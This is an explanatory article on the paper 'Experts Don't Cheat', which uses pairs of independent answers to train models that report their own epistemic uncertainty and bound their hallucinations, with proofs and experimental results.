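# Daniel D. Johnson's "Experts Don't Cheat": finding what a model does not know by training it on pairs of answers

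## Why a predicted probability does not show what a model knows

A machine-learning model that writes text or labels images usually assigns a probability to each possible answer y to a question x. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Daniel D. Johnson, Daniel Tarlow, David Duvenaud and Chris J. Maddison, of Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, ask how to tell whether those probabilities are close to the real ones. They posted the paper as a preprint in February 2024, presented a shorter version at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR that year, and published the full version in July at ICML, also a machine-learning conference.

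The true answer distribution, p(y|x), gives the real probability of each answer y to a question x. If x is a question for experts, p(y|x) is the share of experts who would give answer y. The model's prediction, p̂(y|x), is an estimate of that share. Here, a model "knows" about x when the two agree. When they disagree, the model may make statements that no expert would make or take actions that no expert would risk.

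We cannot measure the gap from the training loss, because the lowest achievable loss depends on how random the answers are and is generally unknown. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with a Brier score (the mean squared error of its probabilities) of 0.15. That could be the best achievable score on a noisy task or a poor score on a task with almost no noise.

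### Two kinds of uncertainty

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the request "Tell me about digit 5641 of π". A model may give the reply "That is 7" a low probability because it has not learned the digit, so that "That is 4" looks just as likely. It may also do this when it has learned the digit, because many other replies are also true, such as "Sure, it's an odd number".

As an invented example, suppose people describe a digit in twenty equally common ways. A model that has learned the digit gives each wording 5%. Now suppose people use only two equally common wordings, both naming the digit, and the model hasn't learned which of the ten digits is right. It spreads its probability evenly over twenty possible answers, so "That is 7" also gets 5%.

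Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in the answers themselves, while epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge of p(y|x). Under the definitions in *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds in classifiers, someone who knew p(y|x) perfectly would have no epistemic uncertainty but would still face aleatoric uncertainty if several answers remained possible. More training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but does not change aleatoric uncertainty. The division between the two depends on what x includes, since adding another feature to x can make some of the apparent randomness predictable.

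### What calibration leaves out

The usual check on predicted probabilities is calibration. Among all questions that receive the same predicted distribution, the answers should occur with the predicted frequencies: of all the days with a 30% forecast of rain, 30% should be rainy. Johnson and colleagues define this through groups, where a group is a set of questions that the model does not tell apart and so gives the same prediction. A model is first-order calibrated if its prediction for x is the average of the true distributions across x's group:

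p̂(y|x) = E[ p(y|X) | X is in the same group as x ]

The groups can be large. A model that ignores the question and always outputs the overall frequency of each answer puts every question in one group and is perfectly calibrated.

A calibrated model can give the wrong probability in every individual case. For example, a model might predict 50% heads for each coin in a batch it can identify as fair, which is exactly right. In a second batch, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, but the model cannot distinguish the two kinds, so it predicts 50% heads for each of these coins too. It is still calibrated, because half of all flips in the batch come up heads, but its prediction is off by 40 percentage points for every coin.

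Statisticians call this part of a model's error, which comes from averaging over questions whose true distributions differ, the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues build on an earlier decomposition in which a classifier's expected score is the sum of a calibration loss, a grouping loss and an irreducible loss from the randomness of the answers. In their medical example, a calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 60% to a group of patients, and 60% of them do have cancer. Yet the true risk could be 100% for half of the group and only 20% for the other half. High accuracy does not rule out such errors either, because a classifier can put every case on the right side of the decision threshold while every one of its probabilities is wrong.

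For a yes-or-no outcome the arithmetic is simple. The total variance of the outcome within a group equals the average variance of the individual flips plus the variance of the true probabilities across the group. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, identify the first term with aleatoric and the second with epistemic uncertainty. Applied to the coins, with a more extreme batch added:

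| Batch | Prediction | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins the model recognises as fair | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% and 10% coins, indistinguishable | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Two-headed and two-tailed coins, indistinguishable | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

First-order calibration constrains the prediction, and with it the total. It leaves the split between the two middle columns open.

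Some of the grouping loss can be detected in ordinary data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take all the cases that a classifier scores at, say, 0.7, divide them into regions by their features, and compare the observed frequencies. If the frequency is 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another, the classifier has given the same score to cases that differ. They found such differences in pretrained vision and language models, particularly on data unlike the training data. But this gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss, because cases within a region may also differ. The method can therefore detect some of what a model does not know, but finding no differences would not confirm that the model knows the answer, which one would want to confirm before trusting it.

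### Why one answer per question is not enough

Suppose someone flips each coin once and writes down the result. The fair batch and the mixed batch both yield half heads and half tails in no particular order. If the model cannot tell the coins apart, the record cannot show which batch was flipped, however long it is. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) make the same point with X-rays in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. A model predicts a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast, either because the scans are ambiguous or because it cannot distinguish clear breaks from clear non-breaks. With only one label per scan, the labels look the same in both cases.

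A theorem in Barber (2020), *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, supports this. It concerns procedures that take a sample of questions, each with one yes-or-no answer, and return an interval for the true probability of "yes" on a new question. The interval must contain that probability at least 95% of the time, whatever process generated the data. Barber proves that if no question comes up twice, any such interval must also contain the answer itself, coded as 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time.

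One flip per coin gives the same kind of record whether every coin is fair or each coin always lands the same way, half of them heads and half tails, with no visible pattern. In the second case, each coin's true probability of heads is 0 or 1 and coincides with its flip, so a valid interval has to cover the flip. Since the procedure gets the same kind of data in both cases, its interval also has to cover the flip when the coins are fair, even though the right answer there is a narrow band around 50%. For fair coins, Barber's formula gives a 95% interval an average length of at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, no matter how many flips are recorded.

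The problem arises because questions don't repeat. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) examines the case where they sometimes do. With n examples drawn from M equally likely questions, guaranteed intervals can shrink towards zero length only if M is well below n². Above n², a sample will probably contain no question twice. For a million examples, that threshold is around a trillion possible questions, so even rare repeats provide a good deal of information.

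### The target: second-order calibration

Johnson and colleagues ask for a model that reports the missing column of the table. Besides its prediction p̂(y|x), the model outputs a matrix Σ̂(x) with a row and a column for each possible answer. The model is second-order calibrated if, for some way of dividing the questions into groups, two things hold in every group:

- p̂(y|x) is the mean of the true probabilities p(y|X) across the group;
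- Σ̂(x) is the covariance matrix of those true probabilities across the same group.

The diagonal entries are variances. For heads, the entry should be 0 in the fair batch and 0.16 in the mixed one. The other entries measure how the probabilities of two answers vary together. If a model has not learned a digit of π, the entry for "That is 7" and "That is 4" should be negative, since at most one can be true. The entry for "That is 7" and "It's an odd number" should be positive.

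This requires accurate reporting. A model that cannot tell any of the questions apart can meet the requirement by putting them all in one group and giving the correct, large covariance. The matrix gives the spread within the group, but it does not show which coins in the mixed batch favour heads.

Defining the spread over a group also answers an objection from Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022). *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* argues that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth, because p(y|x) is fixed for each x, so there is no sample of its values to learn from, and a learner's uncertainty about it depends on prior assumptions. That holds for a single question. But p(y|x) varies across a group of questions that the model treats alike, and the amount of variation is a fact about the world, given the groups.

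*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) uses a weaker definition. It calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among inputs with the same reported distribution over probabilities, the outcome occurs as often as the mean of that distribution implies. This can be tested with one answer per input, but a model could pass without distinguishing fair coins from biased ones. It could report any spread for all the coins it predicts at 50%, because the test compares predictions with the frequency across the group, not with each coin's probability.

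### Why existing estimators can miss the target

Most established methods estimate epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the prediction could vary given the training data. Whether this estimate matches the real gap between the predicted and true probabilities depends on which alternatives the method considers.

In a deep ensemble, researchers train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points and estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much the networks' predictions differ. In the mixed batch, if none of the networks can distinguish a 90% coin from a 10% coin, they all converge on 50%. Their predictions then match, so the estimated variance goes to zero, while the true variance is 0.16.

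Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trace this to bias, the systematic difference between a procedure's average prediction and the truth. Disagreement among networks measures variance around the average prediction, but not an error that all of them share. When a network also estimates the noise in the data, its systematic error is included in that estimate, which makes the aleatoric estimate too high and the epistemic one too low. Greater capacity alone may not remove the bias, because regularisation, the techniques that keep a network from fitting accidents of its training sample, introduces bias even when the network could represent the truth.

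Gaussian process classifiers start with a prior over functions, which includes an assumption about how quickly p(y|x) is likely to change with x, and update it on the data using Bayes' rule. If the true function changes much faster than the prior allows, then as data accumulate, the updated distribution narrows around a function that is too smooth. This happens because Bayes' rule only weighs the functions in the prior against each other and cannot reject all of them. The classifier therefore becomes highly confident in a wrong answer. Johnson and colleagues reproduce this overconfidence on a toy problem.

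Evidential networks have a different weakness. Such a network outputs a whole distribution over possible values of p(y|x) in a single pass, and a narrow distribution stands for high confidence. Bengs and colleagues show that a common way of training these networks, which averages an ordinary loss over the output distribution, does not make the width reflect the network's actual uncertainty. With the usual convex losses, putting all the distribution's weight on its mean never increases the loss. The best output is therefore a spike at 70% whether the training data contain seven heads in ten coin flips or seven million in ten million. Designers can prevent this collapse with a penalty that pulls the distribution towards a wide prior, but then the reported uncertainty depends on the strength of the penalty. Johnson and colleagues find that an evidential network is underconfident where it fits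 well.

Bayesian inference can still learn the true p(y|x) from one answer per question, provided that the prior includes it and the computation is feasible. As Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge, the posterior then concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. For example, suppose a coin's bias changes smoothly with its weight, and the model is given the weight. Flips of coins with nearly equal weights can then substitute for repeated flips of one coin. This is consistent with Barber's theorem, which concerns guarantees that hold for every possible process, because assuming smoothness excludes most processes.

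The disagreement is over how far to trust the assumptions. Ahdritz and colleagues think it is often very difficult or impossible to test whether a model class contains the truth, and Johnson and colleagues expect even the largest models to underfit somewhere. If they are right, a Bayesian error bar is least reliable where the model has missed a pattern, which is also where a user most needs it. Johnson and colleagues therefore change the data instead of the prior, by collecting two independent answers to each question.

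## Predicting pairs, measuring the cheating, and what can be proved

Each training example consists of a question x and two answers, y1 and y2, that two experts gave independently. Johnson and colleagues train the model on these triples with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what actually occurred:

loss = −log p̂(y1, y2|x) = −log p1(y1) − log p2(y2|y1)

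Here p1(y1) is the model's probability for the first answer given only the question, so it is the ordinary prediction p̂(y1|x). The other factor, p2(y2|y1), is its probability for the second answer given the question and the first answer. A language model needs no new parts for this, because the researchers join the question and both answers into one text, which the model predicts from left to right as usual. An image classifier with ten labels needs a larger output layer, with one entry for each of the hundred possible pairs of labels.

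The paper's title comes from an analogy with cheating in school, where peeking at someone else's answer can improve the guess of a student who doesn't know the answer but doesn't help an expert. In training, the model always sees the first answer before predicting the second, and the method measures how much this changes the prediction.

### When the first answer helps

Suppose someone flips each coin twice. Among coins that the model recognises as fair, the four pairs are equally common, and the chance of a second head after a first is still 50%. In the mixed batch of 90% and 10% coins, two heads come up 41% of the time, two tails 41%, and heads-tails and tails-heads 9% each. After a first head, the second flip is heads in 0.41/0.50 = 82% of cases.

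The two flips of any single coin are still independent, but the first flip is evidence about which kind of coin it is. After one head, there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads, so the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that still predicted a 50% chance of heads would be miscalibrated on pairs and have a higher loss.

The same reasoning applies to any group of questions. If p(y|x) is identical across the group, the first answer adds no information and a calibrated model ignores it. If p(y|x) varies, an expert's answer y makes it more likely that the question is one where y is common, so a calibrated model has to raise its probability that the second answer is also y. Training with cross-entropy encourages this because the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real ones, but a model with too little data or capacity can still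 be miscalibrated on pairs.

### Why calibration on pairs is enough

By Theorem 3.2 of the paper, if a model is first-order calibrated on pairs, its single-answer predictions and the covariances implied by its pair predictions are second-order calibrated. The converse also holds, and each calibrated pair predictor corresponds to exactly one second-order calibrated model.

The proof is short. A model that is calibrated on pairs predicts the average probability of each pair across the group. For any one question the two answers are independent, so the probability of a pair is a product:

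p̂(y, y′|x) = E[ p(y|X) · p(y′|X) | X is in the same group as x ]

Summing over every possible y′ leaves the average of p(y|X), so p1 is calibrated for single answers. Subtracting the product of the two single-answer predictions gives, with all averages taken over the group,

p̂(y, y′|x) − p1(y) · p1(y′) = E[ p(y|X) · p(y′|X) ] − E[ p(y|X) ] · E[ p(y′|X) ]

The right-hand side is the standard formula for the covariance of p(y|X) and p(y′|X), the entry that the matrix Σ̂(x) should contain. For the converse, adding the product back to a correct covariance recovers the calibrated pair prediction.

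Second-order calibration is a condition on true probabilities, which nobody observes. The theorem restates it as a condition on pairs of answers, which people can collect, so existing techniques for training calibrated models apply.

The two answers have to be independent. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, extend the result to real-valued measurements and work out what happens when someone forms a pair by using one answer twice. The two halves then always match, so the covariance equals the total variance. For the coins, it would be 0.25 in every batch, including the one the model identifies as fair.

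### Scoring one answer twice

A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to write out the whole matrix. To check one answer y, it is enough to score it twice, first given only the question and then by self-cheating, which means presenting y to the model as if an expert had given it and asking for the probability of y again. Johnson and colleagues combine the two scores into a cheat-corrected variance V and a cheat-corrected confidence C:

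V = p1(y) · (p2(y|y) − p1(y))

C = p1(y) / p2(y|y)

In a calibrated model, V is the diagonal entry of the covariance matrix for y, the variance of p(y|X) within the group. C compares this variance with the size of the prediction, since C = 1 / (1 + V/p1(y)²). It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 only if the model's probability for y is the true one. For the answer "heads":

| Batch | Before self-cheating | After self-cheating | V | C |
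|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins the model recognises as fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% and 10% coins, indistinguishable | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Two-headed and two-tailed coins, indistinguishable | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

V matches the epistemic variance that ordinary calibration left open.

The two scores also distinguish the two cases in which "That is 7" got a probability of 5%. If the model has learned the digit and people use twenty wordings, self-cheating leaves the probability at 5%, so C is 1. If it has not learned the digit and people use two wordings, the supposed expert answer reveals the digit, so the probability rises to 50% and C is 0.1, the chance that the digit is 7.

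### How far off the probability can be

Within a group, the true probability of y has mean p1(y) and variance V, so V is the model's average squared error on that answer. Theorem 4.2 adds an interval by way of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean when only its variance is known. For any β between 0 and 1,

P( |p1(y) − p(y|x)| ≥ √(V/β) ) ≤ β

At 95% confidence (β = 0.05), the interval extends about 4.5 standard deviations to either side. For a bell curve, 2 would be enough, but Chebyshev's inequality holds for distributions of any shape. When the model has little information, V is large and the interval is very wide. For the 90% and 10% coins, V is 0.16, so the half-width is √(0.16/0.05), or about 1.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. The interval therefore excludes no values, even though V is exactly the squared error for every coin in the batch. It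 would start to exclude values only at a confidence level below 36%.

The interval places a probability within ten percentage points at 95% confidence only if V is 0.0005 or less, which corresponds to a typical error of about two points. It is therefore useful mainly for confirming that a model's estimate of a probability is accurate.

### Bounding answers that no expert would give

The exact value of p(y|x) matters less for long written answers, because any particular wording is improbable. The practical concern is whether an expert would ever produce the answer. Johnson and colleagues call an answer a statistical hallucination if the model gives it even though p(y|x) is zero. Examples include false claims that no expert makes and unsafe actions that no expert takes.

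Their Theorem 4.5 states that the share of statistical hallucinations among a calibrated model's answers is at most 1 minus the average of C. They derive it from Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, which implies that a quantity with a positive mean m and variance V is zero or less with probability at most V/(V + m²). With m = p1(y), this bound equals 1 − C.

This bound also has an elementary proof. Let h be the share of questions in the group for which y has probability zero. The average probability of y over the whole group is p1(y), so its average over the other questions is p1(y)/(1 − h). The mean of the squared probabilities across the group is then at least p1(y)²/(1 − h). In a calibrated model, this mean square is the predicted probability of getting y twice, and C is p1(y)² divided by it. So C is at most 1 − h, which means h is at most 1 − C. h equals 1 − C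 when all the nonzero probabilities are the same.

The two-headed and two-tailed coins meet that condition, and so does the unlearned digit. With the coins, 1 − C is 0.5 for "heads", and exactly half of them never land heads. With the digit, 1 − C is 0.9, and "That is 7" is false for nine digits out of ten. The bound is loose for the 90% and 10% coins. It allows up to 39% of them to never land heads, but all of them sometimes do.

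C falls whenever p(y|x) varies within the group, whatever the reason. Johnson and colleagues expect this to matter in realistic settings, where a model may know the facts but not the usual style of answers to a certain kind of question. Its confidence in a true statement would then be low. This errs on the side of caution, but a system that relies on C would hold back good answers as a result.

Such a system needs a decoder, the procedure that selects an answer from the model's probabilities. The paper describes three that keep the hallucination rate at or below a chosen β:

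- Filtering draws an answer with any standard sampling method and withholds it if 1 − C is above β.
- Rejection sampling keeps drawing answers until it finds one for which 1 − C is below β.
- Top-1 search returns the most probable answer for which 1 − C is below β, and abstains if there is none.

With β at 0.05, filtering would withhold "That is 7" for an unlearned digit. The other two procedures would search for a safer answer. If experts sometimes reply "It's a digit from 0 to 9", and do so equally often for every digit, that reply has a C of 1 and either procedure could return it. The limit applies only to the answers a decoder gives, so a model that has learned very little can satisfy it by abstaining or giving uninformative answers.

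### What these proofs assume

Both bounds require that the question affect the choice of answer, and the decision whether to answer, only through the model's outputs. Common methods such as beam search and sampling at any temperature meet this requirement, but a selection rule that uses outside information may not. For example, if the two-tailed coins carried a mark that the model ignored, and a separate program passed on the answer "heads" only for marked coins, every answer would be a hallucination, but the bound would still be 50%.

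The other requirement, exact calibration on pairs, is harder to satisfy, but designers can build in some of its consequences. For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues have the network output the probability of "yes", μ, and a correlation ρ between 0 and 1, then compute V as ρμ(1 − μ), which cannot be negative. In a calibrated model, ρ is the epistemic share of the total variance (0, 0.64 and 1 for the three batches of coins), but the network can still output the wrong ρ. With more labels, they make the table of pairs symmetric, because the order of the two answers should not matter, and add a penalty that discourages negative variances. For written text, they enforce neither symmetry nor nonnegative variance, and C sometimes rises above 1.

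A small miscalibration can make the interval much too narrow. Ahdritz and colleagues prove for yes-or-no outcomes that, if the predicted distribution of pairs is off by 0.01 on their measure of distance, the estimated mean is off by at most 0.005 and the estimated mean square by at most 0.01, so the estimate of V could be off by as much as 0.02. A model's estimate of V could then be 0, giving an interval of no width, when the correct 95% interval from Chebyshev's inequality would have a half-width of 0.63.

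### Intervals that do not need a calibrated model

For yes-or-no questions, Theorem 4.6 drops the calibration requirement. It works with any prediction p̂ of the probability of "yes" and any variance estimate V̂, and corrects the interval using pairs of answers that the model did not train on. Barber's impossibility result does not apply because it concerns data with one answer per question.

The correction rests on an identity. Code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and write p for the true probability of "yes" on a given question. Because Y1 and Y2 are independent for that question, the mean of a product is the product of the means:

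E[ (Y1 − p̂)(Y2 − p̂) ] = (p − p̂) · (p − p̂) = (p − p̂)²

So the squared error, which involves an unknown probability, is the average of a product that can be computed from two answers. With p̂ = 0.5, the product is +0.25 when two flips match and −0.25 when they differ. In the mixed batch, 82% of pairs match, so the average is 0.25 × 0.82 − 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.16. For fair coins, half of the pairs match, so the average is 0. Squaring the deviation of a single flip would give 0.25 for both the mixed batch and the fair coins.

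The procedure divides each product by V̂, or by a small floor ε if V̂ is lower, and averages the results over the held-out pairs. If V̂ is correct, the true mean of these ratios is at most 1, and it approaches 1 as the floor shrinks towards zero. If V̂ is half of what it should be, the mean is about 2. From the sample, the procedure computes an upper confidence limit γ for this mean, which is too low with probability at most α. The corrected interval is

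p̂ ± √( γ · max(V̂, ε) / β )

and it contains the true probability for at least a share 1 − β of questions.

The cost lies in estimating γ. Every ratio is between −1/ε and 1/ε, and Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest way to get a confidence limit for the mean of a bounded quantity, uses only that range. With N held-out pairs it adds

√( 2 · ln(1/α) / N ) / ε

to the sample average. For a million pairs, ε = 0.0004 and α = 0.05, this comes to about 6.1, on a correction factor that is ideally 1. Where V̂ is at the floor, the half-width at 95% grows from 0.09 to 0.24. Lowering the floor doesn't help, because the added term grows as fast as the floor shrinks. With a million pairs, Hoeffding's version cannot get much below ±0.22, however good the model is. Cutting the added term to 0.1 at the same floor would take about 3.7 billion pairs.

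Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, give a tighter limit. For each candidate value of the mean, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value as the observations come in. If the candidate is correct, the gambler has no expected gain and is unlikely to win much. The confidence interval contains the candidates for which the gambler's wealth stays below 1/α. Hoeffding's interval is a special case of this scheme, according to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), but better bets can give a narrower interval when the variance is small. That helps here because most ratios may be far from the extremes. For the mixed coins with a correct V̂, they are only about ±1.6, while the permitted range is ±2,500.

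On a toy problem, Johnson and colleagues found that the betting limits were considerably tighter than Hoeffding's. They also found that the choice of floor matters. With a floor of 0.000001, slight miscalibration made γ very large and the intervals useless. With a floor of 0.25, the highest variance a yes-or-no probability can have, the intervals were equally wide for every question, regardless of V̂.

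The guarantee is an average over questions drawn at random. If 4% of a clinic's cases involve a rare disease, a 95% interval could be wrong for all of them and the guarantee would still hold. The interval could also fail among the cases where the model's reported confidence is highest, whereas the interval for a perfectly calibrated model remains valid after any selection based on the model's outputs. Sorting the outputs into a fixed number of bins and computing a separate γ for each comes closer to this stronger property, but every bin then needs enough pairs.

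Held-out pairs can also be used to correct the model's estimates. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to the reported mean and variance of a yes-or-no predictor, then fit curves that give the average of Y1 and of Y1 · Y2 for each reported value. The second average equals the average of the squared true probability, so the two averages give a corrected variance. The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs. In a simulation with 20 deliberately undertrained networks, a correction based on 20,000 pairs raised the correlation between reported and true variance from 0.10 to 0.74. The guarantee applies to the predictor with the noise added. Without noise, bins or some other added structure, the error in measuring second-order calibration may not vanish in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

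## What the experiments found

Most of these guarantees require the model to be calibrated on pairs, which training does not ensure. Johnson and colleagues therefore ran four experiments to test how well V and C work in trained networks. They chose tasks where they knew the true answer distribution or could estimate it from many human labels, so they could compare the reported uncertainty with the actual error.

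### A curve with fine detail

In the simplest task, the question is a single number x and the answer is yes or no. The probability of "yes" rises and falls as x changes, much faster near x = 0 than further out. The researchers drew 25,000 values of x from a bell curve centred on 0 and gave each value two answers. Every method trained on the same 50,000 answers, but only the pair model used how they were paired.

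The eight networks of an ensemble missed the fast swings near 0 but made similar predictions, so the ensemble gave a low estimate of its uncertainty there. A Gaussian process did the same. The pair model also underfitted this region, but its V closely followed its actual squared error. All the methods were close to first-order calibrated, so an ordinary calibration check would not have revealed the difference.

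The comparison somewhat disadvantages the Gaussian process, because Johnson and colleagues deliberately chose a prior that assumes too smooth a curve. They acknowledge that a standard score for comparing priors might have identified a better prior, but they expect such a mismatch to be harder to detect or correct in real data.

The pair model was itself overconfident beyond x = 3, where a normal distribution puts only about one input in 700. On a second, randomly generated curve, it was overconfident below −3. Calibration is an average over questions like those in the training data, so errors on very rare inputs hardly affect it. Johnson and colleagues suggest combining pair training with a method designed for unfamiliar inputs.

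### Images that people label differently

CIFAR-10H is a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people as one of ten things, such as a cat, a truck or an airplane. The task is to predict what share of people chose each label. People disagree about some photographs because they are blurred or ambiguous. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be high only for photographs that are clear to people but hard for the network.

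The researchers trained each model first on 50,000 photographs from outside CIFAR-10H, with three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested it on the other half. At each training step, they chose two labels at random for each image. They trained the pair models on the two labels together, while the competing methods used them as separate examples.

The researchers make the pair model's 10×10 output table symmetric by adding the network's raw scores to their own transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) before converting them into probabilities. Symmetry alone does not prevent negative variances, which appeared when the models overfitted. In a calibrated model, the following holds for any choice of weights w(y), with the average taken over the group:

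Σ w(y) · w(y′) · p̂(y, y′|x) = E[ (Σ w(y) · p(y|X))² ] ≥ 0

A symmetric table with this property has no negative eigenvalues, and it cannot imply a negative variance for any label. The researchers therefore compute the eigenvalues at every training step and add a penalty of ten times the square of each negative one. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix penalises positive eigenvalues, apparently because of a sign error.)

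To score the models, Johnson and colleagues use the second-order expected calibration error, ECE-2, which measures how far the reported variances are from the actual squared errors. They cannot simply square the difference between the prediction and the observed share of labels, because a share based on 50 people is itself noisy. If n of K people chose label y, they estimate the squared error as

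p̂² − 2p̂ · n/K + n(n − 1) / (K(K − 1))

The last term is the share of pairs of different people who both chose y, which on average equals p(y|x)². For example, if a model predicts 70% for "cat" and 40 of 50 people chose it, squaring the difference between 70% and 80% gives 0.0100, while the corrected estimate is 0.0067.

The researchers then sort all combinations of image and label by reported variance and divide them into 100 equal bins. Within each bin, they calculate the gap between the average reported variance and the average squared error. ECE-2 is the average gap multiplied by the number of labels, so 0 is ideal. Binning tends to make the score slightly too good, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin.

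Johnson and his colleagues repeated the test on a harder version of the task. They split each label into three arbitrary ones, so that "dog" became dog-1, dog-2 or dog-3 in fixed proportions, which adds randomness that no model can remove. They also scrambled the middle pixels of every image in the same way. Since the scrambling is reversible, the true answer distribution stays the same, and any extra error comes from the model.

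The competing methods include the ensemble and the evidential network described earlier. SNGP is a network designed to preserve distances between images, with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. Epinet feeds random numbers into part of the network and measures how much the prediction changes. The naive baseline treats all uncertainty as epistemic and reports p̂(1 − p̂). The researchers trained one pair model on an ordinary image network and another on the SNGP architecture. The figures are averages over eight training runs, summed over labels:

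| Method | ECE-2 | Reported variance | Actual squared error | ECE-2, harder | Reported, harder | Actual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair model, SNGP | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.011 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pair model, ordinary network | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.134 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.112 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
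| Epinet | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Naive baseline | 0.076 | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.521 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Evidential network | 0.377 | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The problem is clearest in the ensemble's result on the harder task. Its actual error nearly tripled, from 0.053 to 0.148, but its reported variance stayed at 0.014, so someone relying on that variance would not have noticed that the task had become harder. The SNGP pair model's reported variance rose from 0.054 to 0.153, almost exactly in line with its error.

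Pair training improved the reported uncertainty but not the predictions. SNGP matched the ensemble's accuracy of 94.9% with or without pair training. The pair model on an ordinary network had a slightly larger squared error than the ensemble and understated that error by about a quarter. The SNGP pair model did better, which suggests that architectures that improve ordinary calibration also help on pairs. Johnson and colleagues chose training settings by how well each model predicted the labels, so they did not tune the pair models for ECE-2.

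The results were less one-sided when the researchers made only one of the two changes, though these figures come from single training runs. With scrambled images and the original ten labels, the SNGP pair model had the lowest ECE-2, at 0.029. The naive baseline scored 0.051, slightly better than the ordinary pair model's 0.056, and the ensemble scored 0.261. Scrambling makes most of the uncertainty epistemic, so the naive assumption is nearly right. It fails badly when the answers are also random. With extra labels and unscrambled images, the naive baseline scored 0.540, compared with 0.010 for the ordinary pair model and 0.020 for the ensemble.

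Ahdritz and colleagues later used CIFAR-10H for a different test and found no advantage for pairs over an ensemble. They trained an ordinary classifier, sorted its predictions into 100 bins, and used two labels per image to estimate how the true distributions varied within each bin. The error in the estimated aleatoric uncertainty (measured as entropy) was 0.307 with two labels per image, 0.308 for an ensemble of eight networks, 0.501 with one label, and 0.026 with fifty.

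This is consistent with the ECE-2 results, because two labels determine the mean and variance of p(y|x) within a bin, but entropy also depends on the rest of its distribution. The procedure also differs in that it corrects a finished classifier instead of training a network on pairs. Ahdritz and colleagues compared the two approaches on FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, each labelled for emotion by ten people. Training on pairs reduced the entropy error from 0.615 to 0.418, while correcting a finished classifier with two labels per image reduced it to 0.349. They caution that the two methods group the images differently, so the comparison is not exact.

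### Statements about the digits of π

The next experiment tests C on written answers. Johnson and colleagues wrote a small grammar that produces true statements about a digit of π. A statement can give the digit, whether it is odd or even, the spelling of its name or the number of letters in the name, and can begin in eight ways, such as "It's" or "Sure, that is". They trained a transformer with 19 million parameters from scratch on requests about particular digits, each followed by two such statements. Early digits came up far more often than later ones, so the model learned the early ones and had to guess many of the others.

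They then drew 120 answers for each of the first 3,000 digits. Because they had written the grammar, they could check whether each of the 360,000 answers was a statistical hallucination, which here means a false or malformed statement.

The paper prints the model's scores for some answers about digit 2506, which it had not learned, and digit 236, an 8, which it had. Converted from logarithms into probabilities, they include:

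| Digit | Answer | Before self-cheating | After self-cheating | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2506 | "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.22% | 2.4% | 0.094 |
| 2506 | "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.51% | 1.8% | 0.28 |
| 2506 | "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| 236 | "That's eight" | 5.7% | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| 236 | "Sure, that is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.79% | 0.84% | 0.93 |

The values for digit 2506 are close to those expected from a guess. One digit in ten is a seven, three of the ten have five-letter names (three, seven and eight), and half are even. But the model did have some information or bias. Two answers that named six had C values of 0.25 and 0.29, so it gave that digit more than a one-in-ten chance.

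For digit 236, the supposed expert answer makes little difference because the model already predicts the digit correctly. Similarly, in the scores for individual words, self-cheating mostly raises the probability of words that state an unknown fact and has little effect on the choice between "It's" and "Sure, that is".

The table also illustrates why an answer's probability is a poor guide to its truth. For the unlearned digit, "That's an even number" has a probability of 2.5%, but it is a guess with about a 50% chance of being true. For digit 236, the true statement "That is 8" has a probability of only 1.9%. A filter based on probability would rank the guess higher, but C is 0.53 for the guess and 0.99 for the true statement.

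#### When C is far above 1

C was sometimes above 1 for the trained model, although 1 is the maximum for a calibrated model. For digit 236, the model once produced "Sure, that is spelled with 8 letters", although no digit's name has 8 letters. This answer had a probability of about 1 in 7,800 before self-cheating and 1 in 115 million afterwards, so C was about 15,000. For digit 2506, the malformed answer "That's spelled E two" had a C of about 4,900.

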